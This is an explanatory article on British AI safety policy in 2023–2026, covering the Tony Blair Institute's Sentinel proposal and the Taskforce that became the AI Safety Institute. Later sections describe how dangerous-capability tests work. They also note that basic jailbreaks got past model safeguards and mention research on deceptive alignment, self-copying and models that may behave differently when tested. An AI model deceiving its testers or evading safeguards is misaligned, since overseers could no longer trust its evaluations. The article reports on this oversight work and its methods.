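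Clifford's position was closer to the one Sunak took at the Royal Society in October. Like Clifford, Sunak began with weapons and cyber attacks, treated loss of control as unlikely but serious, and thought the state should learn more about the models. It is less clear whether they agreed on regulation. Clifford said in June that AI needed global regulation, and The Independent reported that Sunak then wanted Britain to host a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. By October Sunak was refusing to "rush to regulate", though he was speaking mainly about British law.

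This resemblance is hard to interpret because Clifford was already working for Sunak when he gave the interview. He may have brought these views into No 10, or he may have been repeating what he had heard there. Hogarth wrote his essay two months before his appointment, so it is better evidence of what he believed independently of the government.

Public statements also can't show what either man told Sunak in private. Clifford had good reason to speak carefully on television, particularly after the headlines of 5 June, and may have been blunter in Downing Street. Hogarth had demanded a lot in print, but he may have asked for much less once he had a budget and a minister to report to.

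### Clifford and the capacity of the state

In late October 2023, days before the summit, Clifford made the case for it in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*. He wrote that developers had used 100 million times more computing power to create GPT-4 than was used for a leading image-recognition model ten years earlier, and that nobody knew what the next generation would be able to do. He warned that AI could help "bad actors" design and use biological and cyber weapons. He did not mention extinction or a loss of human control.

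His main complaint was that private companies had dominated AI more than any other strategically important technology of the past 200 years, and that governments had "lacked the skills and infrastructure" to examine it for themselves. He wanted countries to build this ability in the public sector, and he thought the Taskforce was a good start. He also wrote that companies should not "mark their own homework", an expression that Sunak used in his speech of 26 October. The two men, or the people who drafted for them, were probably using the same prepared wording, but the texts don't show who thought of the phrase.

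The article appeared under Clifford's title as the prime minister's representative, so it may have followed an agreed government message. After the summit, he was a little more open about loss of control. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, also an official text, he named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest risks, and explained the second as advanced systems acting "in ways that are not aligned with our values and intentions". He wanted more scrutiny of companies that build potentially dangerous systems and thought those "with a narrower focus should be free to innovate". Hogarth had made the same distinction between general and narrow AI in April, but with far harsher rules for general AI.

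Clifford spoke more freely after returning to his own firm. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview about the summit and his career, he said he was "not a doomer on AI in the way that some people are". He didn't find it very helpful to discuss "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. He preferred to consider several possible futures and prepare for any that had a meaningful chance of happening. He thought people who ruled out change on the scale of the Reformation were too sure of themselves. His doubts about P(doom) help explain his answer on TalkTV, where the presenter had asked him for that kind of estimate.

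In the same interview he said that "state capacity", a government's ability to get things done with its own people and equipment, would be very important for AI, and that even a government that only wanted to regulate AI would need more of it than most countries had. He was interested in this before he worked for Sunak. For four years, until he became chair of ARIA, he had written a newsletter largely about AI, China and public funding for research.

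Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned Clifford in 2024 to write a plan for making the most of AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is mostly about growth and adoption. Clifford recommended increasing the computing power in the country's public AI research facility at least twentyfold by 2030, creating special zones for data centres and helping public services try out and buy AI more quickly. He wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier. He advised ministers to check whether each measure helped people trying to do "new and ambitious things" in Britain. Clifford was now urging the state to help create more private frontier companies, whereas Hogarth had wanted in April 2023 to take frontier development away from them.

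He also addressed safety, recommending that the government "continue to support and grow" AISI. He wanted any new regulation of frontier models to protect the trust AISI had built with companies. He supported AISI because it had been the first institute of its kind to test frontier models before deployment and because its success gave Britain influence abroad. He did not base this case on extinction. He may also have been defending his own work, since TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) describes him as "instrumental" in setting up the institute.

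The plan is imperfect evidence of what Clifford thought in 2023, because Kyle had asked him about opportunities, and anyone who accepted that commission would have written mostly about growth. But he reasoned in it much as he had about catastrophe, which he had treated as a possibility serious enough to prepare for whatever its exact odds. He wrote that nobody could be certain how AI would develop, and that the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" were much greater than the risks of doing too much.

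Clifford is therefore better described as an advocate of a state that can understand and use AI than of concern about extinction. In 2023 he wanted government to have the skills to test dangerous models, and in 2025 he wanted it to have computing power, data and technical staff as well. He took extinction seriously enough to say on television that it could happen, but he never made it his main argument in his 2023 articles and interviews. Hogarth did, so he is much more likely than Clifford to have pressed it on ministers, though he had no official post until after Sunak announced the summit.

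## The Tony Blair Institute report compared with what the government did

On 13 June, six days after Sunak announced the summit, TBI published a long plan for AI under the names of Tony Blair and William Hague, two politicians Sunak had good reason to listen to. Hague is a former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, and Sunak had taken over his seat in Parliament in 2015. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed Sentinel, the national laboratory, along with dozens of other measures, from labels on deepfakes to a fund for retraining workers. Several of its proposals resemble things the government did that year, but ministers had announced some of those before the report came out.

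### A state that did not see AI coming

Blair and Hague complained mainly that the British state had failed to foresee the progress of AI and lacked people who understood it. They wrote that government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict". They said official advisers had overlooked the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, until ChatGPT made headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, made "little to no mention" of language models or AGI.

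They blamed this partly on the history of the subject. Until about 2012 few researchers took neural networks seriously, particularly in Britain. When neural networks succeeded, the leading expertise developed at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the country's senior academics were often not involved. A minister who consulted eminent professors might therefore get advice that was years out of date.

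Hogarth found that DSIT had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, which suggests the Tony Blair Institute report was right about the shortage. Others were saying so too. In the Taskforce's first progress report, published in September, Hogarth quoted a remark that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had made in May: "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Clifford also wanted the state to be able to examine AI for itself. Ministers could have got the idea of hiring AI researchers from the institute or from any of these people.

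Blair and Hague thought most AI companies had behaved responsibly so far, but they didn't want to rely on that continuing, because competition gives companies a reason to put safety second and a company that controlled advanced AI might become more powerful than the state. Yet they wanted ministers to take more advice from the same companies and to bring the companies' experts into government for a year at a time. They proposed a code of conduct to limit regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the people who regulate it, but insisted the code must not be "onerous".

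### Existential risk, the last of six

Blair and Hague sorted the dangers of AI into six kinds: technical, ethical, social, economic, security and existential. Biased hiring software is one of their technical risks, and a criminal who uses AI to create a nerve agent is a security risk. They covered existential risk last, in one sentence, writing that AI systems smarter than humans and "inadequately aligned" might pursue their objectives in ways that involve "the seizure of ultimate control". The sentence doesn't specify whether anyone would die, and the word "extinction" doesn't appear in the report. They acknowledged that the six kinds differ in likelihood and scale, but did not estimate any probabilities.

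The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) didn't mention existential risk in its press release. Its list of practical steps begins with a tenfold increase in computing capacity, and the report's lead author, Benedict Macon-Cooney, spoke of "the next generation of superstar companies". TBI continued to promote the economic benefits of AI. By 2024 it was claiming that AI could save the government £37 billion a year, according to the New Statesman (2026).

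The practical proposals show more concern than the list or the press release. Blair and Hague wrote that the world was moving "closer to creating superintelligent machines". They wanted governments to discuss international bans on AI that can copy itself or deceive people strategically. They also thought agentic AI, which acts by itself to achieve a goal, might be too dangerous to develop beyond a certain level. The chapter on Sentinel set out a plan for a state that thought superintelligence was possible and wanted to be able to contain it. In the March white paper, ministers had only proposed to monitor existential risk.

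### The working authors

The web edition names Blair, Hague and seven contributors. The title page of the PDF edition, *A New National Purpose* by Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), also lists four authors: Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth. Phillips worked in No 10 as a special adviser, a political appointee whom a minister chooses personally. Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’* dates this post from April 2020 to September 2022, when Boris Johnson was prime minister. Phillips therefore left before Sunak took office in October 2022.

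Phillips described the job in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. He was a neuroscientist who had just finished his PhD when Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, recruited him. During the pandemic he argued for mass testing with quick, cheap tests, even though they missed more infections than laboratory tests. It took him months to persuade the government, which he blamed on the inability of the officials in charge to judge a technical argument. He and his co-authors made a very similar complaint about AI in 2023.

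Phillips was also worried about AI before he left No 10. A few days before the summit, he wrote in The Spectator (2023) that his team there often talked to AI researchers and "grew increasingly concerned" about what they heard.

Some of the researchers were frightened of their own technology and did not know how to control it. So at least one group in Downing Street shared this concern before Sunak became prime minister. But special advisers lose their posts when their minister leaves office, and nothing in Phillips's account shows that Sunak's staff got the concern from them.

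Phillips knew Clifford. While in No 10, he had helped set up ARIA, the research agency that Clifford later chaired, and he told Statecraft that Clifford and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, "come to me from time to time and ask for input". He was talking about ARIA and gave the interview after the 2024 election, so this does not establish that he and Clifford discussed Sentinel in the spring of 2023. Blair and Hague wrote that ARIA's leadership "understands the pivotal moment the UK is in" and was very likely to focus on AI, so they apparently had some idea of what Clifford or Gur thought, though they could have got it from public remarks.

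In the acknowledgements, Blair and Hague thanked Nathan Benaich, who writes the State of AI report with Hogarth, three people at DeepMind, and Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty. The government had quoted Warner in April when it announced the Taskforce's funding. Ideas could easily have passed between these people and ministers in either direction long before TBI published anything.

### How Sentinel would have worked

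Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to be an "elite public-sector physical laboratory" with close links to companies. Its researchers would develop ways to test advanced AI systems and understand why they behave as they do, focusing on the most capable models of the day. They would also look for ways to control and contain such systems, and help design regulation as they learned. Some tests would have to stay secret, because a new model trained on the questions might pass without being safe.

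Sentinel's second objective was to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, so that governments had a source of advice they could trust. As an example, Blair and Hague suggested that it might assess whether superintelligence was likely within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". This is the most radical idea in the report, but they didn't explain who would have to slow down, what finding would trigger a slowdown or how Britain could get American companies to comply. They did specify that Sentinel itself should not push AI capabilities forward unless safety improved too.

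The remaining objective was to support a wider range of research. Blair and Hague feared that companies were concentrating on large language models because these were easiest to sell. They wanted the state to fund research on algorithms that people could understand and control, hoping that some would eventually match language models while being safer.

To do this, Sentinel would need access to the inner workings of the companies' models. Blair and Hague thought companies could start by pledging to share code and other details, and that the law might require this if other countries agreed. In return, Sentinel could offer them public data for training. Later, international law might make membership compulsory for AI companies above a certain size. Companies might also have to let Sentinel evaluate their most powerful models before supplying them to participating governments. This is narrower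 than pre-deployment testing, because a company could still release the same model to the public without any evaluation.

Blair and Hague set four conditions, which they called "red lines", and predicted that Sentinel would probably fail if ministers crossed any of them:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge of AI
- the same freedom from bureaucracy as ARIA, and the ability to recruit top technical staff
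- a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading AI laboratory
- strong information security, to stop leaks to hostile powers and to contain dangerous systems

Blair and Hague loosely compared Sentinel, their proposed laboratory, to Cern and hoped foreign governments would join. They also wanted it to become, within about five years, the "brain" of an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to keep nuclear energy safe and peaceful. Cern does research but doesn't regulate anyone else's. Blair and Hague justified combining the two roles with the slogan "regulation is research; research is regulation". Nobody yet knew which tests an AI model should have to pass, so they thought regulators would need to work with researchers.

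### What it would have cost

The government's review of computing, completed in March 2023, had proposed a national research facility with 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train models. Blair and Hague wanted 30,000, the number they estimated OpenAI had used to train one model. They also wanted exascale capacity (a billion billion calculations per second) within a year instead of by 2026, and said Britain should rent it if it couldn't build it in time.

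The Tony Blair Institute report recommended at least £2 billion a year for ARIA over the next Parliament. The agency had begun with £800 million in total, and Phillips told Statecraft after the 2024 election that its budget would reach £400 million a year by the following year. He was recommending money for an agency he had helped to create and already believed in.

Blair and Hague objected that the Taskforce's £100 million was less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the £100 million was an initial sum and not a budget for one year. They gave no budget for the Sentinel laboratory, but cited DeepMind's spending of about £1 billion a year as a reference point. They wrote that not funding the laboratory at all would be better than funding it too little to matter globally. They thought the government was spending £200 million to £300 million a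 year on AI in total. A laboratory on DeepMind's scale would have cost three to five times as much.

They hoped to pay for all this by reviewing major spending commitments, and said the extra resources should be on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway, or Labour's planned green investment fund. But the only programme they named for cutting was the Alan Turing Institute's AI work, whose funding they wanted to redirect to Sentinel. That money could have covered only a small part of the cost.

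### Seven recommendations and their fate

| Recommendation, 13 June 2023 | Government's earlier position | Later decision or position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce chair reports directly to the prime minister | 24 April: the Taskforce will report to the prime minister and the technology secretary | 18 June: Hogarth is to report to both | Already under way |
| Dissolve the AI Council | 29 March: ministers promise to review its role | 21 June: final meeting | Already under way |
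| A public laboratory to test advanced AI | 24 April: the Taskforce is to work on the safety of models | 26 October: Sunak announces AISI | Partly adopted |
| Ten times the planned computing capacity, and exascale within a year | About £900 million for computing, with exascale by 2026 | 26 October: Sunak cites "almost a billion pounds" | Not adopted at that scale |
| End the Alan Turing Institute's AI work and give the money to Sentinel | 24 April: its chair welcomes the Taskforce in the official announcement | 12 September: its chief executive appears before peers as a witness on language models | Not adopted in 2023 |
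| Free the Taskforce from Treasury rules | 24 April: the Vaccine Taskforce is the model | September: the usual Treasury spending controls apply | Not adopted |
| At least £2 billion a year for ARIA | £800 million in total | After the 2024 election: £400 million a year expected | Not adopted |

On 24 April, seven weeks before TBI published its advice, the UK government said that the Taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It announced the same reporting line for Hogarth five days after the TBI report came out, so TBI's advice was not the source of the arrangement. Blair and Hague may have missed the April announcement, or they may have wanted the technology secretary removed from the arrangement, which did not happen.

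TBI also advised the government not to give the Taskforce a precise mission too soon. It recommended that the Taskforce begin with an exploratory phase and then propose its priorities to the prime minister. The government did nearly the opposite. When ministers appointed Hogarth, they had already chosen safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit.

It is harder to tell whether the government followed the advice on Treasury rules. Ministers promised Hogarth the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which sounds like the "Vaccine Taskforce-level freedoms" that Blair and Hague had asked for. But ministers had used the same model in April, and they left the Treasury's controls in place.

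Blair and Hague thought the Alan Turing Institute had "demonstrably" failed to keep Britain at the forefront of AI and should concentrate on digital twins, computer models of physical objects or systems. Three months later its chief executive, Jean Innes, gave evidence alongside Hogarth to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry. Peers evidently still regarded the institute as a source of expertise on large language models, the technology Blair and Hague said it had missed.

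### The end of the AI Council

The AI Council was a committee of independent experts that had advised ministers since 2019. Blair and Hague wanted the government to dissolve it and seek "meaningful input from leading global tech companies" instead. The Council met for the last time eight days after Blair and Hague published this advice.

Officials had already planned a replacement before that meeting. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), DSIT's director of digital and technology policy described a looser arrangement in which experts from across the technology sector would advise when asked, and he invited the Council's members to take part. DSIT probably did not devise this in eight days in response to a think tank's report.

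The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), an official notice of 7 July, gives two reasons to think the change began earlier. Members' fixed terms of up to three years were running out, and ministers had promised in the March white paper to review the Council's role. The Council's future was in doubt well before June, but a review need not lead to abolition, so TBI's advice might have made the decision easier.

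Some Council members disliked the way the debate about AI was going. On 6 June Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, wrote to the technology secretary, Chloe Smith. Lawrence (2023) supported the white paper's plan to rely on existing regulators and warned her "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats". Ministers do not seem to have closed the Council to get rid of critics like him, since DSIT intended to keep consulting its members and Lawrence gave evidence to peers in the same session as Hogarth that September.

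DSIT also closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which worked on the responsible use of data and AI. A spokesperson told Computing, in *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board*, that members had served fixed terms and that the department now wanted a broader group of experts without a formal board. Paul Scully, the technology minister, gave Parliament much the same explanation for ending the AI Council, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Blair and Hague had not mentioned the data ethics board, so TBI's report could explain only the Council's closure, whereas a general preference in DSIT for informal advice explains both.

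Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the Council, told a Lords committee that she no longer had an official role and learned what the government was doing on AI mostly from the press, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

At their last meeting, the Council's members had also discussed where Britain should focus its research on AI safety, and said it should aim to influence AI technologies before companies released them. Their ideas about safety were similar to those of Blair and Hague, who had dismissed the Council as part of an outdated system of advice.

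### Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute

AISI is the most plausible case of TBI's influence. Blair and Hague proposed a lasting public laboratory for testing the most capable models when the government had only a taskforce, and four months later Sunak announced a permanent institute. They probably also had access to him, given their prominence and Hague's connection with Sunak's constituency.

But by the time the report came out, Sunak already had several of the ideas that seem to link it to AISI. The Independent had reported his interest in versions of Cern and the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI a week earlier, and the three companies had already promised access to their models. On 13 June, as TBI published its plan, Hayward (2023) wrote in *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?* that the government had already been briefing journalists about a tougher approach. The published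 evidence doesn't show whether TBI helped to shape these ideas in private or heard what the government was planning and wrote it into the report.

TBI had published an earlier report by Blair and Hague in February, a month before the government announced the Taskforce. That report could have affected decisions made before the June report. However, the February proposals that Blair and Hague repeated in June were about science advisers in No 10, research institutes, procurement, public data and ARIA's budget, and they presented Sentinel as a new idea in June.

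Some resemblances have a common source. In June Blair and Hague proposed that companies should report any training run that used more than a certain amount of computing power. Ministers had raised nearly the same possibility in March, citing the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Blair and Hague also drew on that think tank's work on computing and thanked Jess Whittlestone, who worked there. Both groups were reading the same small literature, so they would have reached some of the same conclusions without any contact.

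Blair and Hague also wanted Britain to seek a loose, non-binding agreement on AI with all countries, including China, and a statement signed by international leaders. The declaration that China and 27 other countries signed at Bletchley Park fits this description. First summits commonly produce non-binding statements, and Sunak had announced this one before TBI published its advice. China's inclusion is more unusual, though Blair and Hague cited climate talks as a precedent.

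AISI lacked most of the features that would identify Sentinel as its source. Sunak did not propose that the institute coordinate a slowdown, become a regulator or take over the Turing Institute's money. Companies gave it access voluntarily, and its chair, Hogarth, was an investor who had never run an AI laboratory. AISI did share some features with Sentinel, such as public funding, technical staff and tests of the most capable models, but almost anyone designing such a body in 2023 would have included them.

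Sunak also had his own adviser on AI, Henry de Zoete. According to a profile on the website of the Oxford Martin School, where he later became a visiting fellow, de Zoete led the work to set up AISI. He may well have read TBI's report, but the profile doesn't mention it. Blair and Hague argued for a public testing laboratory before Sunak announced one. Their support may have made Sunak more confident that both main parties would back it, which would have mattered to a prime minister facing an election within about 18 months.

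## What the Taskforce did under Ian Hogarth

Hogarth had no official post when Sunak made his announcements of early June 2023. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June and began to describe the Taskforce's money as safety funding on 12 June, the day of his London Tech Week speech. The UK government named Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register of his posts and holdings, gives two earlier starting dates, 12 June and 14 June, but even 12 June is too late for him to have prompted either announcement as chair. Ministers presumably spoke to him before they appointed him, and he may have pressed his views on them then, but the terms of his appointment don't indicate that he did.

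Hogarth's influence is easier to see in his time as chair, when he had a budget and staff and published regular accounts of how he used them.

### What ministers asked him to do

Hogarth's appointment kept the arrangements made in April. He would report to Sunak and the technology secretary, and the Taskforce would follow the model of the Vaccine Taskforce and start with £100 million. Safety research before the summit was a new task, and it would be his main one for the next few months. The Taskforce was also to inform work on international "guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards.

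Ministers kept their April aim of "sovereign" British capability. The Taskforce was still to "help build UK capabilities in foundation models", but ministers now linked this to finding and tackling the models' safety problems. Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, continued to talk about growth.

By September Hogarth was describing a narrower job. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that the prime minister had told him to build a research team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He didn't mention the public-service pilots planned in April, either there or in his October report, although the first should have started by then.

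The Taskforce therefore moved towards safety in two steps. Sunak had put safety first by 12 June, before Hogarth could do anything as chair. The older industrial aims then disappeared from the Taskforce's reports over the summer, while Hogarth was in charge. He is more likely to have influenced the second step, though he credited the mission to Sunak, and another team in DSIT may simply have taken over the pilots. Nate Burnikell, now a leader of AISI, was "Head of Safety" in the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. His job title suggests that safety was at first only one part of the organisation.

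### Researchers, advisers and partners

Hogarth began hiring in July with Nitarshan Rajkumar, the researcher already working for Donelan's department. He measured progress by his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which he called the team's core performance measure in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). In *Our fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024), he gave a fuller account of his first year.

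| Date | Researchers | Combined frontier experience | Partner organisations | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | Not stated | None reported |
| September 2023 | Not stated | Over 50 years | 4 in the initial set | Planned with outside specialists |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 150 years | 11 | Demonstrations for the summit |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 | Pre-deployment testing begun |
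| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not stated | Not stated | First results published |

Total years of experience is a crude measure, because a few senior recruits can raise it sharply and it doesn't measure the quality of their work. But within eight months the department went from one specialist to more than 20, at a time when AI companies were paying very high salaries for the same people. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce report of October 2023.

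Hogarth recruited Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, as research director. David Krueger, who worked on alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the research. In October Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, arrived at the same time, but by February she and Krueger had both left their roles. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, then became a research director, as did Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who was to study AI's effects on society.

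Sunak also helped with staff. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, left No 10 to become the Taskforce's director, and No 10's data science team worked with the researchers on computing. Ilott, a close ally of the prime minister's office, managed the civil servants, which mattered because Hogarth was keeping his other work. The conflict-of-interest agreement described by DSIT allowed Hogarth to continue his normal duties at Plural, his investment firm.

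The first advisory board had seven members. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The others were Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement; Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who was there to speak about AI in everyday services; and Clifford, the vice-chair.

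Hogarth also paired his small team with outside specialists. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the risk of cyber attacks, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on AI's social effects. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement in May, was to help the Taskforce work with other scientists. By late October Hogarth had added Apollo Research, which looks for "deceptive alignment", where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

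These choices fit what Hogarth had written in April much better than they fit the Taskforce's original purpose. Someone appointed to help hospitals and tax offices buy AI would have had little reason to recruit specialists in alignment. This is some of the best evidence of his influence, but there is a strong rival explanation, which is that any chair with the same instructions would probably have hired from the same small group. Very few people in 2023 knew how to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and many of those who did had taken up the subject because they feared losing control of AI.

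Hogarth remained worried about the pace of AI after he took office. On 12 September he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that, if he had to choose, he would call language models "underhyped". He said, much as he had written in April, that a race to build very powerful AI was under way. He expected about ten models on the scale of GPT-4 by the middle of 2024, up from one originally, and thought it was still an open question how safe this spread would be.

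### The risks they chose to study

Hogarth said in September that an AI could increase the threat of cyber attacks if it got better at writing software, and the threat from disease if it got better at modelling biology. For the summit, his team prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

By February 2024 he had turned these subjects into a programme of tests. The researchers working on misuse would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks. Another group would study how AI affects individuals and society. A third would test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI, and a fourth would try to defeat the safeguards that companies build into their models.

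None of the four progress reports contains the word "extinction" or the phrase "God-like AI". Hogarth had dropped the language of his essay but kept part of its concern. A system that could copy itself and deceive people would have some of the abilities needed to escape human control. Finding those abilities would not show that the system was likely to use them, let alone that it could kill everyone.

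Tests also appealed to people who thought the fear of extinction was misplaced. Hogarth reported that Yann LeCun welcomed AISI because he hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field full of speculation. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, welcomed it too. They could agree that the state should measure what AI models can do even though they disagreed about AI's future.

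### How a test for dangerous capability works

Researchers begin with a particular harm, such as someone without much training making a biological weapon. They work out what that person would need to know or do, and turn this into questions and tasks that experts can mark. They give these to the model, sometimes with extra software that lets it take actions as well as answer questions. The results matter most when compared with what people could do without AI, since a model adds little danger by repeating information that anyone can find in a library.

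A model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it, so testers also try "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In April 2024 the institute ran its first published tests, on models already available to the public, and found that even basic jailbreaks worked. It also found that the models could supply knowledge useful for harm in some subjects but struggled in others.

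Government researchers testing whether a model could help with biological weapons can't type classified details into a system running on a company's computers, and they don't want to spread dangerous knowledge themselves. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Irving said the testers instead ask about a harmless virus and see whether the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice on it. If it can, he said, "it can do the same thing for the dangerous virus".

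His argument is reasonable for skills that carry over from one virus to another, such as planning an experiment or working out why it failed. It is weaker where work on a dangerous virus requires special knowledge. If a company has removed that knowledge from the model's training data, a good score on the harmless virus could make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

Cyber tests can be more direct, because researchers can build a computer network and see whether the model breaks into it. One of the institute's tests has 32 steps, imitates an attack on a company's network, and would usually take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In 2026 the institute's researchers found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* article carried by *The Indian Express* that May.

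A test can reveal a danger but can't prove that a model is safe. Irving told TIME that the science was not yet strong enough to rule out every risk, and that with the access the institute then had, researchers could do some of the necessary experiments only inside the companies. Hogarth's researchers could now check some of the companies' work, as Clifford and Sunak wanted, but the companies still decided how much the researchers saw.

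### The promise of access and what followed

Sunak announced the companies' promise of "early or priority access" on 12 June, before Hogarth was in charge. According to TIME, Sunak had got the three company heads to agree to it when they met on 24 May. They may have settled the wording later, since it does not appear in that day's joint statement.

Two people who knew about the meeting told TIME that Sunak asked the company heads why they had signed a declaration comparing the risk of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. This must be the extinction statement, but the Center for AI Safety published it six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations. Neither possibility would make Hogarth responsible for the promise.

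The promise was vague because No 10 and the companies had negotiated its wording but not the technical details. After the speech, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what it meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. With these, researchers could have examined how a model works inside instead of only studying its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then ask for them too.

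Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They admitted in private that asking had been a mistake. But the tests would now run on the companies' computers, and a company that could watch them might adjust its model to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves.

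In September 2023 Hogarth wrote that the AI companies had committed to "deep model access". On 30 October, more than four months after Sunak's speech, he was still working with them "to secure" it. At the summit, companies agreed to let governments test their next models, and in February 2024 Hogarth reported that pre-deployment testing had begun.

TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people who knew about the Gemini Ultra test said it found no significant new risks. The institute often kept its results secret and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders therefore could not easily judge whether the tests had made any model safer.

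By 2026 there was better evidence of this. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attempts to break models' safeguards, said companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. The Indian Express reported that the institute had by then found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it had tested. But the institute still had no regulatory power, and the companies did not tell its researchers how they had trained their best models.

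Foreign governments can also interfere with voluntary access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing. But in September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* says the Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

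President Trump had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had examined them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* more strongly called this a White House "ban", and reported that it ended after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. By October the institute was again getting major American models before their release. Hogarth had built a team that companies were willing to work with, but neither he nor the people who later ran it day to day could force companies to cooperate.

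In April 2023 Hogarth wanted to outlaw private attempts to build God-like AI, but the Taskforce he later chaired could not delay the release of any model. Sunak, not Hogarth, decided against new legislation, so the Taskforce's lack of power is better evidence of the limits of Hogarth's role than of a change in his beliefs.

### From temporary taskforce to permanent institute

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that he would create AISI, and Hogarth wrote four days later that the Taskforce's work would continue there. Donelan presented the founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament in November. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and his researchers carried on with the tests they had planned.

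In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had wanted to show that government could build the skills to evaluate AI, so it gave demonstrations at the summit, and the government published a paper on the risks just beforehand. He presented AISI as one of two results of this effort and wrote that Sunak and Donelan had decided to "double down on the bet" they had made on the Taskforce.

The dates fit only part of this account. Sunak announced AISI six days before the demonstrations and on the same day the paper came out, so neither the summit audience's reaction nor the public response to the paper can have persuaded him. But he knew by then that Hogarth could recruit, and he would have been much less likely to make the Taskforce permanent if it had still had one researcher in October. Hogarth's hiring therefore probably made AISI easier to create, although Hogarth had an obvious interest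 in presenting his organisation as a success.

### What has lasted

AISI has survived two changes of prime minister. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also set up a team to study criminal misuse. Hogarth said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the institute's "focus from the start has been on security". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was disappointed by the change.

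Hogarth was partly right. His first advisory board had been full of security officials, and cyber and biological threats were his first examples. But in October 2023 he had also listed harm to society, which is more than a security question, as one of the Taskforce's four subjects. The institute kept studying loss of control under its new name. By 2026 its researchers were investigating whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, which could make a dangerous system look safe.

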